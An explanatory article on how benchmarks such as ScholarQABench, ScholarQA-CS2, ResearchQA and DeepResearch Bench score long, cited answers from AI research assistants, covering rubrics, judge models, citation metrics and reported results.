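# Benchmarks for AI research assistants that answer questions from the scientific literature: ScholarQABench, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench

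## What do these benchmarks test, and how can a long answer be scored?

A research assistant is an AI system that finds sources and writes a cited answer to a research question. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a procedure for scoring the answers, used to compare systems. Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 are designed to score long, cited answers: ScholarQABench, its successor ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists ScholarQABench and DeepResearch Bench among the common public tests.

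*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025), a suite of tests for scientific AI agents that includes ScholarQA-CS2, illustrates the task with a computer science question: "How is diversity typically evaluated in recommendation systems?" These systems choose which films, songs or news stories to show a user. Researchers measure diversity as well as accuracy because ten near-identical stories may each suit the reader's taste and still make a poor list.

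*Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software framework for testing news recommenders, implements several standard measures of diversity. Intra-list distance is the average dissimilarity between the items in one list. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly recommendations are spread across the available items, and a ranking score called α-nDCG gives less credit to an item that repeats a topic from higher up the list. The framework also adds five measures of "normative" diversity, which come from theories of democracy and concern such things as whether alternative voices appear. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that a team has to define diversity before it can pick a metric, and may need several metrics to capture different aspects.

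A good answer would therefore name the common metrics, explain what each one captures, and cite a paper for each. The word "typically" also calls for a judgement about what most of the field does, and one paper is poor evidence for that. Two specialists could both answer well using different metrics, in a different order, with hardly a sentence in common. An answer could also be accurate in every sentence but omit the normative measures.

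Most research assistants write such an answer using retrieval, which means fetching passages from papers or web pages for the model to use. In this example, one passage might be the paragraph of a paper that defines intra-list distance. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024), the paper that introduced ScholarQABench, found that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, invented 78 to 90% of its citations when it answered without retrieval.

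A deep research agent is a research assistant that is meant to search the web in several rounds, analyse what it finds and write a high-quality report. For the diversity question, it might first find a survey that uses the term "normative diversity", then search for that term. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, define the agent's task this way and explain why its work is hard to evaluate. Commercial agents do not expose their reasoning or searches, so an evaluator can examine little except the finished report, and a complex research question almost never has a definitive answer to check the report against.

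### Why short-answer tests were not enough

Earlier benchmarks avoided this problem by asking questions that have a definitive answer. In Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), *PubMedQA*, the questions are mostly titles of biomedical papers, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" The system receives that paper's abstract with the conclusion removed, and must reply yes, no or maybe. Scoring takes no judgement, since the reply either matches the experts' label or does not. The system does have to infer the answer from the reported results, which in the statins abstract include atrial fibrillation in 16% of one group and 33% of the other. But it doesn't have to find the paper or compare it with other trials whose results might differ.

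Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) moved from abstracts to full papers in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. Their dataset, QASPER, has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on natural language processing. People who had read only the title and abstract wrote the questions, and a separate group answered them from the full text. More than half of the text-based answers need evidence from several paragraphs, so QASPER is a fair test of reading. However, the answers average about 15 words. In a sample of 200 questions, two thirds applied only to the paper they were asked about ("What other political events are included in the database?"), whereas a question like the one about diversity doesn't start from a particular paper.

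LitQA2 comes closer, because the system has to search the literature itself. For *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues wrote its 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. One question is by what factor active olfactory receptor genes in mouse neurons increase their contacts with certain regions of the genome. Each answer had to appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. The team threw out any question that a person or an AI system could answer from another source.

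That rule makes LitQA2 easy to score but limits what the scores measure. The diversity question is different, because dozens of papers are relevant to it and no single one settles it. By 2024 the team's own system, PaperQA2, was right on 85.2% of the LitQA2 questions it chose to answer, against 73.8% for annotators who had a PhD or were studying for one. Counting the questions left unanswered, the two scored about the same (66.0% and 67.7%). So machines could already match specialists at finding a single fact, but it was still unclear whether they could survey a field. Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench partly because earlier tests assumed that one paper holds the answer.

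The survey *Deep Research* (2025) similarly separates search-oriented benchmarks, which test whether an agent can find information, from research-oriented ones, which also test whether it can reason over what it finds and write it up. It classes DeepResearch Bench as research-oriented, and the other three benchmarks belong in that group too.

### Why word overlap fails on long answers

An answer that runs to several paragraphs can't be scored with a simple answer key. One method is to have an expert write a reference answer and count the words that the system's answer shares with it. QASPER already did this, using a score called F1 that combines the share of the reference's words found in the answer with the share of the answer's words found in the reference. The method was rough even for 15-word answers. When Dasigi and colleagues scored their annotators' answers against one another, the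 annotators reached only 60.9 points out of 100. Some of the shortfall came from annotators' mistakes, since about a quarter of the answers in a checked sample were wrong, but F1 also takes points off a correct answer for using different words from the reference.

ROUGE, a family of scores from research on automatic summarisation, applies the same idea to longer texts. One version, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested it on ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The paper included two methods that made no attempt to answer the question. Copying out the question five times scored 16.9, and giving a randomly chosen answer to a different question scored 15.5. Both beat RAG, an established retrieval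 system, which scored 14.1.

ROUGE-L was also unreliable for high-scoring answers. Krishna and colleagues' own system, then first on the public leaderboard, scored 24.4 on the validation questions, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet when people compared the two kinds of answer, they chose the human one 68% of the time and the system's 14%. When the researchers replaced the passages the system had retrieved with random Wikipedia paragraphs, its ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. The dataset partly explains that result, because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the system hardly needed to look anything up. Still, a score that hardly changes when the sources are random is of little use for judging a research assistant.

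For the diversity question, suppose the reference reads "intra-list distance is the most common metric" and a system writes "most studies compute how dissimilar the recommended items are from each other". The two sentences have the same content but share almost no words. A longer answer also matches more words simply because it contains more of them. *All for law and law for all* (2025), which describes a system for legal research, gives both reasons for dropping ROUGE from its evaluation.

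The problem is not limited to ROUGE. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices, then checked 12 automatic metrics against the results. None reliably predicted which answer the specialists preferred. The explanations suggest that this is because counting shared words measures neither factual accuracy, which came up most often, nor completeness, which decided the choice twice as often as it had for the non-specialists in an earlier study.

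Expert judgement took 15 to 30 minutes per comparison, which is too slow for a developer who wants to test a new version every week. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 depending on the field, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues attributed this to people giving different weight to the many qualities that go into an overall verdict, and recommended scoring qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy separately.

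### How the newer benchmarks score an answer

All four benchmarks follow that advice, and all use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another system's answer by written instructions, for most of the scoring. ScholarQA-CS2, for example, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returns a number for each point it was told to check.

In most cases those points come from a rubric, a list specific to one question. A rubric for the diversity question might include "explains intra-list distance" and "says that definitions of diversity differ". Bragg and colleagues publish a real rubric with nine items, for a user's question about how AI hallucination is linked to AI bias. The first item requires a definition of both terms, and another requires an account of their shared causes. ScholarQABench and ScholarQA-CS2 call a rubric item an "ingredient". Rubrics are useful because they replace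 one hard question, whether an answer is good, with several easier ones about whether it contains a particular thing. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchQA*, suspect that a judge model lacks the expert knowledge to pick the better answer well without help, and a rubric can supply some of that knowledge. However, an answer earns nothing for a good point that the rubric's makers did not think of.

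Coverage is the share of rubric items that an answer addresses, with partial credit. If an answer fully addresses two of four equally weighted items, half-addresses a third and misses the fourth, its coverage is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

Two further scores assess citations. Citation recall is the share of claims in an answer that their citations support. If an answer on diversity makes ten claims and the cited papers back eight of them, recall is 80%. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. If the same answer has 20 citations and 15 of them support their claims, precision is 75%. An answer with one correctly cited claim and nine uncited ones has 100% precision but only 10% recall. Neither score measures whether the answer is complete or whether the cited papers were sensible ones to rely on. For example, an answer that described only one obscure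 diversity metric, with a correct citation, would score 100% on both.

These are all forms of absolute scoring, in which each answer gets its own score, like the 62.5% above. The alternative is pairwise comparison, in which a person or a judge model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, as Xu and colleagues' specialists did. Absolute scoring is convenient because new systems can be added without rerunning the old ones. But Du and colleagues found in early trials that a judge model tends to give uniformly high marks to reports it sees one at a time. DeepResearch Bench therefore has the judge score each new report alongside a stored reference report. Pairwise comparison is better at separating answers of similar quality, but it doesn't show whether either one is good.

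Whichever method a benchmark uses, someone has to check the judge, and two statistics are common in these checks. One is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise and fall in exact proportion). Bragg and colleagues had two versions of Gemini score the same set of systems, found a correlation of 0.995, and adopted the cheaper version. A judge that marked every answer exactly 20 points too low would still correlate perfectly with a fair one, so a high correlation does not mean that the scores are equal. Two judge models can also correlate with each other while both give scores that experts would disagree with.

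Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which a judge model and human experts prefer the same answer. Yifei and colleagues report 74% for their rubric-based judge, compared with 50% by chance. Xu and colleagues' specialists often disagreed with one another, so 100% is not a realistic target.

The table describes each benchmark as first released. *Nature* published the ScholarQABench paper in February 2026. The abstract in infoDOCKET's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026) gives the same number of new questions as the 2024 version.

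| Benchmark | Released | Questions | Fields | Source of the questions | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQABench | November 2024 | 2,967 new, plus 2,426 from three older datasets | Computer science, physics, biomedicine, neuroscience | Experts with or studying for a PhD; older datasets | Correctness, citations, quality of content and organisation |
| DeepResearch Bench | June 2025 | 100 (50 English, 50 Chinese) | 22 topic areas | Experts, with topics in proportion to real user queries | Report quality relative to a reference report; citations |
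| ResearchQA | September 2025 | About 21,400 | 75 research fields | A language model working from published survey articles | Coverage; pairwise preference |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 2025 | 100 in the test set | Computer science | Users of a public research assistant | Coverage, relevance, citation recall, citation precision |

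## What does ScholarQABench measure?

ScholarQABench combines seven datasets, and no single score covers all of them. Three come from older tests in which each question concerns one paper. Experts wrote new questions for the other four, and each question should take several papers to answer. The benchmark can measure different things in different datasets, because some questions come with an answer, some with a rubric and most with neither.

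| Dataset | Field | Questions | What comes with each question | What the benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 | True or false | Accuracy, citations |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes or no | Accuracy, citations |
| QASA | Computer science | 1,375 | Written answer based on one paper | Word overlap (ROUGE-L), citations |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | Rubric | Rubric and general criteria, citations |
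| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | Nothing | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | Nothing | Citations |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | Expert's written answer | Relevance, coverage, organisation, citations |

Asai and colleagues made two of the older tests, SciFact and PubMedQA, harder by removing the source material they originally supplied. Systems used to check SciFact's biomedical claims against 5,000 abstracts, but in ScholarQABench they have to search 40 million passages for the evidence. The team also removed the abstract that came with each PubMedQA question and dropped the questions whose answer was "maybe".

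QASA consists of detailed questions about a named machine learning paper, such as what side effects a design choice has. ScholarQABench scores the answers with ROUGE-L, despite the known weaknesses of measuring word overlap. GPT-4o scored 21.2 on QASA without retrieval and 18.3 with it, but the drop may reflect wording more than answer quality.

Six experts with PhDs wrote the biomedicine and neuroscience questions. Each expert picked a paper, often a review article, and wrote up to ten questions that its authors might have had in mind during their research. One question is how CRISPR/Cas9 compares with other gene-editing tools in efficiency and precision. The experts did not have to check that the literature contained an answer, and the team could not afford written answers to all 2,759 questions. The benchmark scores only citations on these questions because citations can be checked without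 a reference answer.

These two sets make up 93% of the 2,967 new questions. The benchmark therefore judges content on multi-paper questions using only the other 208, of which 100 have rubrics and 108 have written answers. The paper's abstract mentions "208 long-form answers", apparently counting the rubrics as answers.

### How the computer science rubrics were made

Professors, postdoctoral researchers and research scientists wrote the 100 questions in ScholarQA-CS, which cover topics from computer networks to human-computer interaction. Two other annotators then produced the rubrics, following two-stage instructions.

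In the first stage, the annotator spent about 40 minutes searching Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar without help from language models. The annotator listed the points that a correct answer needed, each in one to four sentences, and copied supporting passages from the papers. Annotators could include a point without a supporting passage if they knew it was true but couldn't find a source. An answer that lacked a "must-have" item would be misleading or incomplete, while "nice-to-have" items were helpful but could be left out of a short answer.

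In the second stage, the annotator spent another 20 to 50 minutes reading answers to the same question from four AI systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, the commercial search assistant Perplexity Pro, and an unpublished prototype. The annotator could then add, change or delete rubric items and paste text from the AI answers as supporting quotes. The finished rubrics have an average of 4.4 items, with an average of 4.4 quotes per item.

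The second stage makes sense, since 40 minutes is not long to survey a topic, but it let AI-written text into the standard for judging AI answers. Asai and colleagues publish one rubric in full, for a question about which public datasets researchers use to evaluate type inference (automatically working out whether a piece of code handles a number, text or something else) in Python. One supporting quote recommends the public datasets on Google's BigQuery service, which include weather records and have no obvious place in an answer. The quote has no source link, which the instructions allowed only for text from the AI answers, so it probably came from one of those.

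The team later scored GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro as well. If seeing their answers biased the rubrics at all, it probably helped those two systems against OpenScholar, the team's own system, which was not one of the four whose answers the rubric writers saw.

### How the rubric becomes a score

The rubric accounts for 60% of an answer's score on ScholarQA-CS. A judge model from OpenAI grades how fully the answer covers each rubric item, from 0 to 1. Must-have items count twice as much as nice-to-have ones. The other 40% comes from criteria that are the same for every question: length, expertise, citations and excerpts from the sources.

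The type inference rubric has four must-have items:

- define the goal of type inference
- stress why it matters for Python
- discuss how to evaluate such systems, including the metrics
- list and describe the public datasets

Its one nice-to-have item is an explanation of the different kinds of method. The weights total 9. Suppose an answer fully describes the datasets, half-defines type inference, fully explains the kinds of method and leaves out the rest. It earns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points out of 9, or 44.4%. If it also gets 80% on the general criteria, its final score is 0.6 × 44.4 + 0.4 × 80 = 58.7.

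The question asked for only one of the four must-have items. Assuming the same general marks, an answer that described every dataset perfectly but included nothing else would earn 2 points out of 9 and a final score of 45.3, while one that supplied all the background but named no datasets would earn 7 points and score 78.7. Real answers are rarely so lopsided, but Asai and colleagues found that annotators often asked for background, elaboration and challenges that the question did not strictly require. This can disadvantage a system that answers directly, because language models are good at producing background.

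The general criteria can also change a score considerably. Asai and colleagues do not report how they divide the 40% among these criteria, but if each counted for 10 points, an answer with no citations and no excerpts would lose 20 points however good its content was. They acknowledge that systems that lack either citations or excerpts tend to score poorly even when they do fairly well on everything else.

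### Grades for relevance, coverage and organisation

ScholarQA-Multi pairs each question with a written answer instead of a rubric. Twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote questions about recent work in their own fields and then answered them, using ordinary search engines but no language models. On average, an answer took 56 minutes, was about 290 words long and cited six papers.

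The judge here is Prometheus, an openly available model trained to grade text. It compares the system's answer with an expert's and gives it three grades from 1 to 5. An answer that keeps digressing gets a 3 for relevance, and it gets a 5 only if every part helps to answer the question. For organisation, the lowest grade is for scattered, contradictory points and the highest is for a flawless logical structure.

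Coverage here is a grade for breadth and depth together, not the share of rubric items that an answer addresses. An answer gets 1 if it misses several core lines of research or concentrates on one, 3 if it gives a satisfactory overview of several representative papers, and 5 if it covers a diverse range of papers and viewpoints in enough detail to understand them.

The team used two versions of Prometheus because the one that worked best for coverage and organisation sometimes scored relevance much too high, especially for GPT-4o. They also tried having models grade overall usefulness, but the scores were too high, so people graded it instead. None of the three automatic grades measures whether the statements in an answer are true.

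### OpenScholar and the results from 2024

OpenScholar, the system that Asai and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, first collects passages from its own store of open-access papers, Semantic Scholar and a web search limited to academic sites. A second model ranks the passages by relevance to the question, taking citation counts into account, and keeps no more than three from any one paper. For multi-paper questions, a language model receives the ten best passages, drafts an answer and then writes at most three comments on it. If a comment identifies missing content, the system searches again. It revises the draft after each comment and finally checks that claims needing a citation have one.

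The team ran this process with several language models. OpenScholar-GPT4o uses GPT-4o. OpenScholar-8B uses a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which the team trained further on about 130,000 examples, many of them produced by OpenScholar. The main content scores from the 2024 preprint were as follows.

| System | ScholarQA-CS score (out of 100) | ScholarQA-Multi average grade (1 to 5) |
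|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 41.9 | 3.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple retrieval | 46.7 | 4.22 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 4.12 |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 45.0 | 4.01 |
| GPT-4o, simple retrieval | 52.4 | 4.03 |
| OpenScholar-GPT4o | 57.7 | 4.51 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 3.82 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | 4.15 |

The published margins between these systems differ between versions of the paper. The abstract of the 2024 preprint puts OpenScholar-8B 5% ahead of GPT-4o and 7% ahead of PaperQA2 in correctness. The abstract of the February 2026 *Nature* version, which Price (2026) reproduces in *Journal Article*, gives 6.1% and 5.5%. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), repeats the newer figures. They match the differences between the ScholarQA-CS scores already in the preprint's results (51.1 against 45.0 and 45.6), so the later abstract seems to correct the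 summary rather than report a new experiment. The margins are in percentage points; in relative terms, OpenScholar-8B scored almost 14% higher than GPT-4o.

Retrieval alone accounted for 7.4 points of OpenScholar-GPT4o's 12.7-point lead over plain GPT-4o, and the rest of the process added 5.3. Ranking the passages mattered most. Without that step, OpenScholar-GPT4o's score fell from 57.7 to 52.4, compared with 55.1 without self-criticism. Removing self-criticism from OpenScholar-8B made almost no difference to its correctness, perhaps because a small model is worse at using feedback.

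PaperQA2's score may be too low because Asai and colleagues had to run it on papers they could download freely, whereas its developers also had access to some paywalled papers.

The two columns of the table sometimes rank systems differently. OpenScholar-8B beat simple retrieval with the same base model by 4.4 points on ScholarQA-CS, but got a slightly lower grade than simple retrieval on ScholarQA-Multi. Perplexity Pro came last on ScholarQA-CS, behind even a small model with no retrieval, but third of these eight systems on ScholarQA-Multi. Differences between the two sets of questions could explain some of this. The general criteria may explain more, because the team copied Perplexity's answers from its website and could not recover the citation details. A low score on ScholarQA-CS can therefore reflect missing citations and excerpts as well as missing content.

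*Nature* published these results in 2026, but they date from 2024. The GPT-4o in the table is the May 2024 version. According to a *Nature* article that Price quotes, companies such as OpenAI added "deep research" tools to their commercial models in the 14 months after the preprint and made them much more accurate.

Ai2, the Seattle institute that developed OpenScholar with the University of Washington, introduced its next system, Ai2 Scholar QA, in *Organized Literature Synthesis with Attribution* (2025). Scholar QA searches more than 100 million abstracts and 11.7 million full papers. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), it developed into the report writer in Asta, the institute's current research assistant.

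### The comparison with expert-written answers

The most widely reported finding comes from a human evaluation in which sixteen scientists compared AI answers with the 108 expert-written ones in ScholarQA-Multi. Twelve of the scientists had also written answers, but none judged their own questions. In each comparison, a scientist graded one human and one AI answer without being told which was which, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

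They preferred OpenScholar-GPT4o's answer 70.0% of the time and the human answer 23.2%. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer 50.8% of the time and the human answer 36.9%. For GPT-4o without retrieval, they preferred the model's answer 31.9% of the time and the human answer 54.2%. The *Nature* abstract rounds the models' win rates to 70%, 51% and 32%.

The result for OpenScholar-GPT4o is hard to attribute to chance, but the result for OpenScholar-8B is weaker. If each of the 108 questions counts as one vote, its lead of 51 to 37 falls slightly short of statistical significance.

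The scientists preferred the OpenScholar answers mainly for their coverage. They graded OpenScholar-GPT4o 0.9 points above the human answers for coverage and OpenScholar-8B 0.7 points above, although OpenScholar-8B's answers were less well organised and less relevant. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. The OpenScholar answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which may have influenced some choices.

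The human answers were good, but the specialists who wrote them spent only about an hour on each. Writing a better answer is impressive for a system that takes a minute or two, though it is a much lower standard than a published review article would set.

It is less clear whether the winning answers were more accurate. The scientists spent about five minutes on each comparison, while specialists in Xu and colleagues' study needed 15 to 30 minutes. Asai and colleagues warn that the scientists may have judged the overall quality of the writing without carefully checking facts and citations.

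One published example suggests that this did happen. The question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The human answer gave 10 to 100 nanometres as the best particle size. OpenScholar-GPT4o's answer included the claim that capsules of 100 to 200 micrometres, at least a thousand times wider, can cross the barrier and deliver drugs. Capsules that size would not fit through the brain's capillaries. The evaluator gave the AI answer full marks for coverage and relevance, and preferred it because it listed more kinds of capsule.

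Evaluators sometimes penalised weak sources. One physicist gave OpenScholar-GPT4o full marks for coverage on a question about recent experiments, but complained that the experiments it described were too old.

### Two annotators' preferences and rule-of-thumb weights

Bragg and colleagues, whose ScholarQA-CS2 builds on the computer science questions, point out two limitations that the original team had already acknowledged. The first is that the rubrics reflect the preferences of two annotators. Someone who knew that these annotators liked an opening definition and a paragraph on challenges could raise a system's score by instructing it to always include both, even when they didn't help the reader.

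The second is that the team set the weights by rule of thumb, and the choice can decide which system wins. Suppose one system gets 70% on the rubric and 50% on the general criteria, while another gets 50% and 90%. With the 60/40 split, the second wins by 66 to 62. With an 80/20 split, the first wins by 66 to 58. The paper doesn't show that 60/40 is closer to what a researcher would want.

The benchmark is also dated. The annotators finished the ScholarQA-CS rubrics in July 2024 and the ScholarQA-Multi answers in September 2024, and Asai and colleagues advise anyone using them to ignore papers published later. In a question about the "latest" work on a method, "latest" therefore means as of 2024, and a system that answers with the best papers of 2026 may lose marks.

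## What did its successor, ScholarQA-CS2, change?

ScholarQA-CS2 still scores long answers to computer science questions against rubrics, but its questions come from real users, a language model writes the rubrics, and citations make up half of the final score. Bragg and colleagues released it in August 2025 as part of AstaBench and presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Ai2, their institute, describes the target answers as comprehensive reports in the style of a deep research agent.

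### Questions from real users

Specialists wrote the ScholarQA-CS questions for the benchmark, whereas the ScholarQA-CS2 questions come from people seeking answers through OpenScholar's public demo. On 21 February 2025, Bragg and colleagues randomly sampled 8,000 demo queries of at least three words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each query by language, field, clarity, completeness and type. The type label separated requests for information from search terms and from messages that only tested the system, such as "can u write?"

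The team drew 200 queries at random from about 3,500 that were in English, concerned computer science and made a clear research request. Four authors then checked the 200 by hand for clarity, quality and whether they could be answered from the literature, and kept 100.

One of the 100 questions is, in full, "how the AI hallucination is linked to the AI bias". A specialist would probably have said whether "bias" meant social prejudice or a systematic error in a model's output. Either meaning is acceptable under the rubric, which seems fair, since the user may not have had a specific one in mind.

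Drawing questions at random keeps the test close to what users of this tool ask. But the filters removed every question outside computer science, so a high score is only indirect evidence of how well an assistant answers questions about medicine or psychology. They also removed the vaguest requests, so the test reveals little about how well an assistant handles badly worded questions.

The 100 questions from ScholarQA-CS became a development set, on which developers can try changes before running the real test. Bragg and colleagues gave these questions new rubrics, using the method they had devised for the new questions.

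### Turning ten AI answers into a rubric

The team collected answers from eight research assistants and from two models without retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of relying on two annotators. All the answers date from before 24 June 2025.

A judge model extracts the points presented as necessary in each answer, along with specific details that illustrate them. Under its instructions, each point should contain one requirement. It labels a point "answer critical" if an answer would be useless without it, and "valuable" if the point is helpful but dispensable. In the instructions' example, a question asking for datasets that test how well language models write code, identifying the most common datasets is critical, but explaining the theory behind one of them is not.

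The judge model then groups points that mean the same thing, and each group becomes one rubric item. For the question about diversity in recommendation systems, if seven of the ten answers explained intra-list distance in different words, those seven points would become a single item. If none of the ten mentioned the "normative" measures, the rubric would have no item for them, and explaining them well would not raise a later answer's coverage score.

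This method is called pooling, and Bragg and colleagues took the idea from TREC, a long-running series of contests for search systems. A TREC collection can contain millions of documents, far too many for people to read for every query, so the organisers gather the top results from the competing systems and ask human assessors to judge only those. Documents that no system ranked highly usually count as irrelevant.

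ScholarQA-CS2 uses its ten systems much as TREC uses its contestants, as a source of candidates. But a TREC assessor can reject a document even if every contestant ranked it first. In ScholarQA-CS2, a language model both extracts the points and decides how important they are, and Bragg and colleagues don't describe a person checking the result. If several answers share a mistake or a digression, it can end up in the rubric.

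The published rubric for the hallucination question shows how this works in practice. It has five critical items:

- define AI hallucination and AI bias
- explain the causes they share
- explain how bias contributes to hallucination
- explain how hallucination spreads and amplifies bias
- describe the relationship as running in both directions

The four valuable items are real-world examples, remedies, specific mechanisms and the implications for fields such as medicine and law.

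Most of this is a sensible outline of an answer. But the last critical item nearly follows from the two before it, so an answer that explains both directions of influence will probably earn credit twice for the same content. Someone who asks how hallucination is linked to bias may well know what both words mean, so an answer without definitions would still be useful. The annotators of ScholarQA-CS also liked definitions. Replacing two people with ten AI answers makes a rubric less dependent on individual taste, but AI systems also share habits, such as opening with a definition.

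Each item also comes with examples from the pooled answers. One of them is a claim, given without a source, that AI systems hallucinated symptoms for Black patients 34% more often than for white patients. The judge model uses these examples only as a guide to the kind of content that counts, and an answer does not have to repeat them. However, the coverage instructions don't require the judge to check whether a statistic is true. An answer with an invented figure could get full marks for real-world examples, and would lose points only if the problem lowered its citation scores.

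Pooling may also favour the systems whose answers went into the pool. Bragg and colleagues list eleven systems designed to write literature reports but do not say which eight they used. The pool cannot have included anything based on GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.

### From four scores to one

To measure coverage, the judge model scores an answer 0, 1 or 2 on each rubric item. Its instructions illustrate the scale with a question about benchmarks for medical text. An answer that only names datasets gets 1 on the item about datasets, and one that also describes them gets 2. The judge must give its reasoning and point to the evidence in the answer.

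Critical items count twice as much as valuable ones. Suppose an answer scores 2, 1 and 0 out of 2 on three critical items, and 2 and 1 on two valuable items. As fractions of full marks, the critical scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5 and double to 3. The valuable scores add another 1.5, for a total of 4.5. The maximum is 8 (6 for the critical items and 2 for the valuable ones), so coverage is 4.5/8, or 56%.

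On the hallucination question, the five critical items account for 71% of the possible score and the other items for the remaining 29%.

Relevance is the share of paragraphs that help answer the question. The judge considers every paragraph and lists the irrelevant ones, so an answer with one irrelevant paragraph out of ten gets 90%. The standard is fairly lenient because useful background counts as relevant. If the question is about the conditions of horses in South Africa, the instructions allow a paragraph on animal welfare there in general but exclude one on the welfare of pigs.

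This score gives developers some reason not to pad answers to try to meet more rubric items. It does little to discourage padding that stays on topic, because a paragraph of familiar background counts as much as one that answers the question directly.

The other two scores are citation recall and citation precision. For both, a citation generally needs a supporting quote from the source to earn more than half credit. The final score is the plain average of all four. If the answer with 56% coverage had 90% relevance, 80% citation recall and 75% citation precision, it would score about 75%.

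The new formula gives much less weight to content. The rubric made up 60% of the score in ScholarQA-CS, and coverage now makes up 25%. Suppose two answers both have 95% relevance. One covers half of the rubric and gets 90% on both citation scores, for a total of 81. The other covers three quarters of the rubric but gets 65% on both citation scores, for a total of 75. Some researchers would prefer the fuller answer and check the citations themselves.

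The ScholarQA-CS paper had listed its rule-of-thumb weights as a limitation. The equal average in ScholarQA-CS2 is simple and easy to recalculate, but it is also a rule of thumb. Bragg and colleagues offer no evidence that researchers care equally about the four qualities, and they still count essential points twice as much as optional ones.

### What AstaBench holds constant

AstaBench contains 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems, ranging from finding papers to running whole experiments. It also supplies the testing conditions, because Bragg and colleagues wanted to separate how well a system reasons from what it can search. PaperQA2's limited access to papers had made the two hard to tell apart in the 2024 results.

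They therefore provide shared search tools and a shared collection of papers. The collection covers more than 200 million papers and handles about 1.5 billion queries a year, according to Ai2 figures reported by the trade publication AIwire (2025). A system can search for papers or individual passages, look up who cites a paper, and find an author's other work.

The search tools for ScholarQA-CS2 return only papers from before 1 May 2025, so a system tested years later can search the same literature as the first systems. A newer model could still know about later work from its training.

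The suite also records cost, because a developer can often raise a score by running a system many times and combining the results. AstaBench logs each system's language model usage and converts it into dollars using a fixed price list. If Ai2 updates the list, it recalculates the cost of every system, so that a company's price cut does not make newer results look more efficient than older ones.

These controls do not cover every system in the results. Bragg and colleagues sort systems into three groups by the tools they use:

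- ReAct, a simple agent, uses only the standard tools.
- Asta Scholar QA and OpenScholar search the same date-limited papers through their own software.
- Elicit, SciSpace Deep Review, OpenAI Deep Research, Perplexity Sonar Deep Research, You.com's research service, STORM, and two systems from FutureHouse called Crow and Falcon all use their own search.

Most of the last group are commercial products, and comparing them with Asta Scholar QA means comparing whole services. If one scores well, the reason could be its language model, search engine or access to other sources.

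The answers also come from different dates. Elicit submitted its answers on 3 April 2025 and SciSpace on 13 June. The team ran Perplexity between 3 and 7 August with access to the open web, so it could find papers that the shared tools would have excluded. The team did not use Perplexity's setting for academic sources, which at the time switched off web search completely.

Gemini 2.5 Flash converted the plain text from five of the outside systems into the required format, which divides a report into sections and lists the citations in each. Any citation Gemini missed would have lowered that system's score.

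### Results from 2025

The scores below come from the revised paper. An update in October 2025 changed the instructions for AstaBench's paper-search tasks, which altered some overall figures from the launch. The update did not concern ScholarQA-CS2. Each score has a 95% confidence interval based on how much results varied across the 100 questions.

| System | Language model | Search | Score (out of 100) | Cost per question |
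|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with tables | o3 | Shared papers | 88.7 ± 1.2 | $2.93 |
| Asta Scholar QA with tables | Claude Sonnet 4 | Shared papers | 87.9 ± 1.2 | $1.31 |
| Asta Scholar QA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shared papers | 87.7 ± 1.4 | $0.13 |
| Asta Scholar QA | Claude Sonnet 4 | Shared papers | 86.2 ± 1.4 | $0.39 |
| Asta Scholar QA | GPT-5 | Shared papers | 85.9 ± 1.6 | $1.10 |
| Elicit | Several | Own | 85.5 ± 1.6 | Not reported |
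| SciSpace Deep Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | Own | 84.6 ± 1.3 | Not reported |
| FutureHouse Crow | GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini | Own | 81.1 ± 1.7 | $0.11 |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | Shared papers | 79.8 ± 3.5 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | o3-deep-research | Own | 79.4 ± 1.4 | $1.80 |
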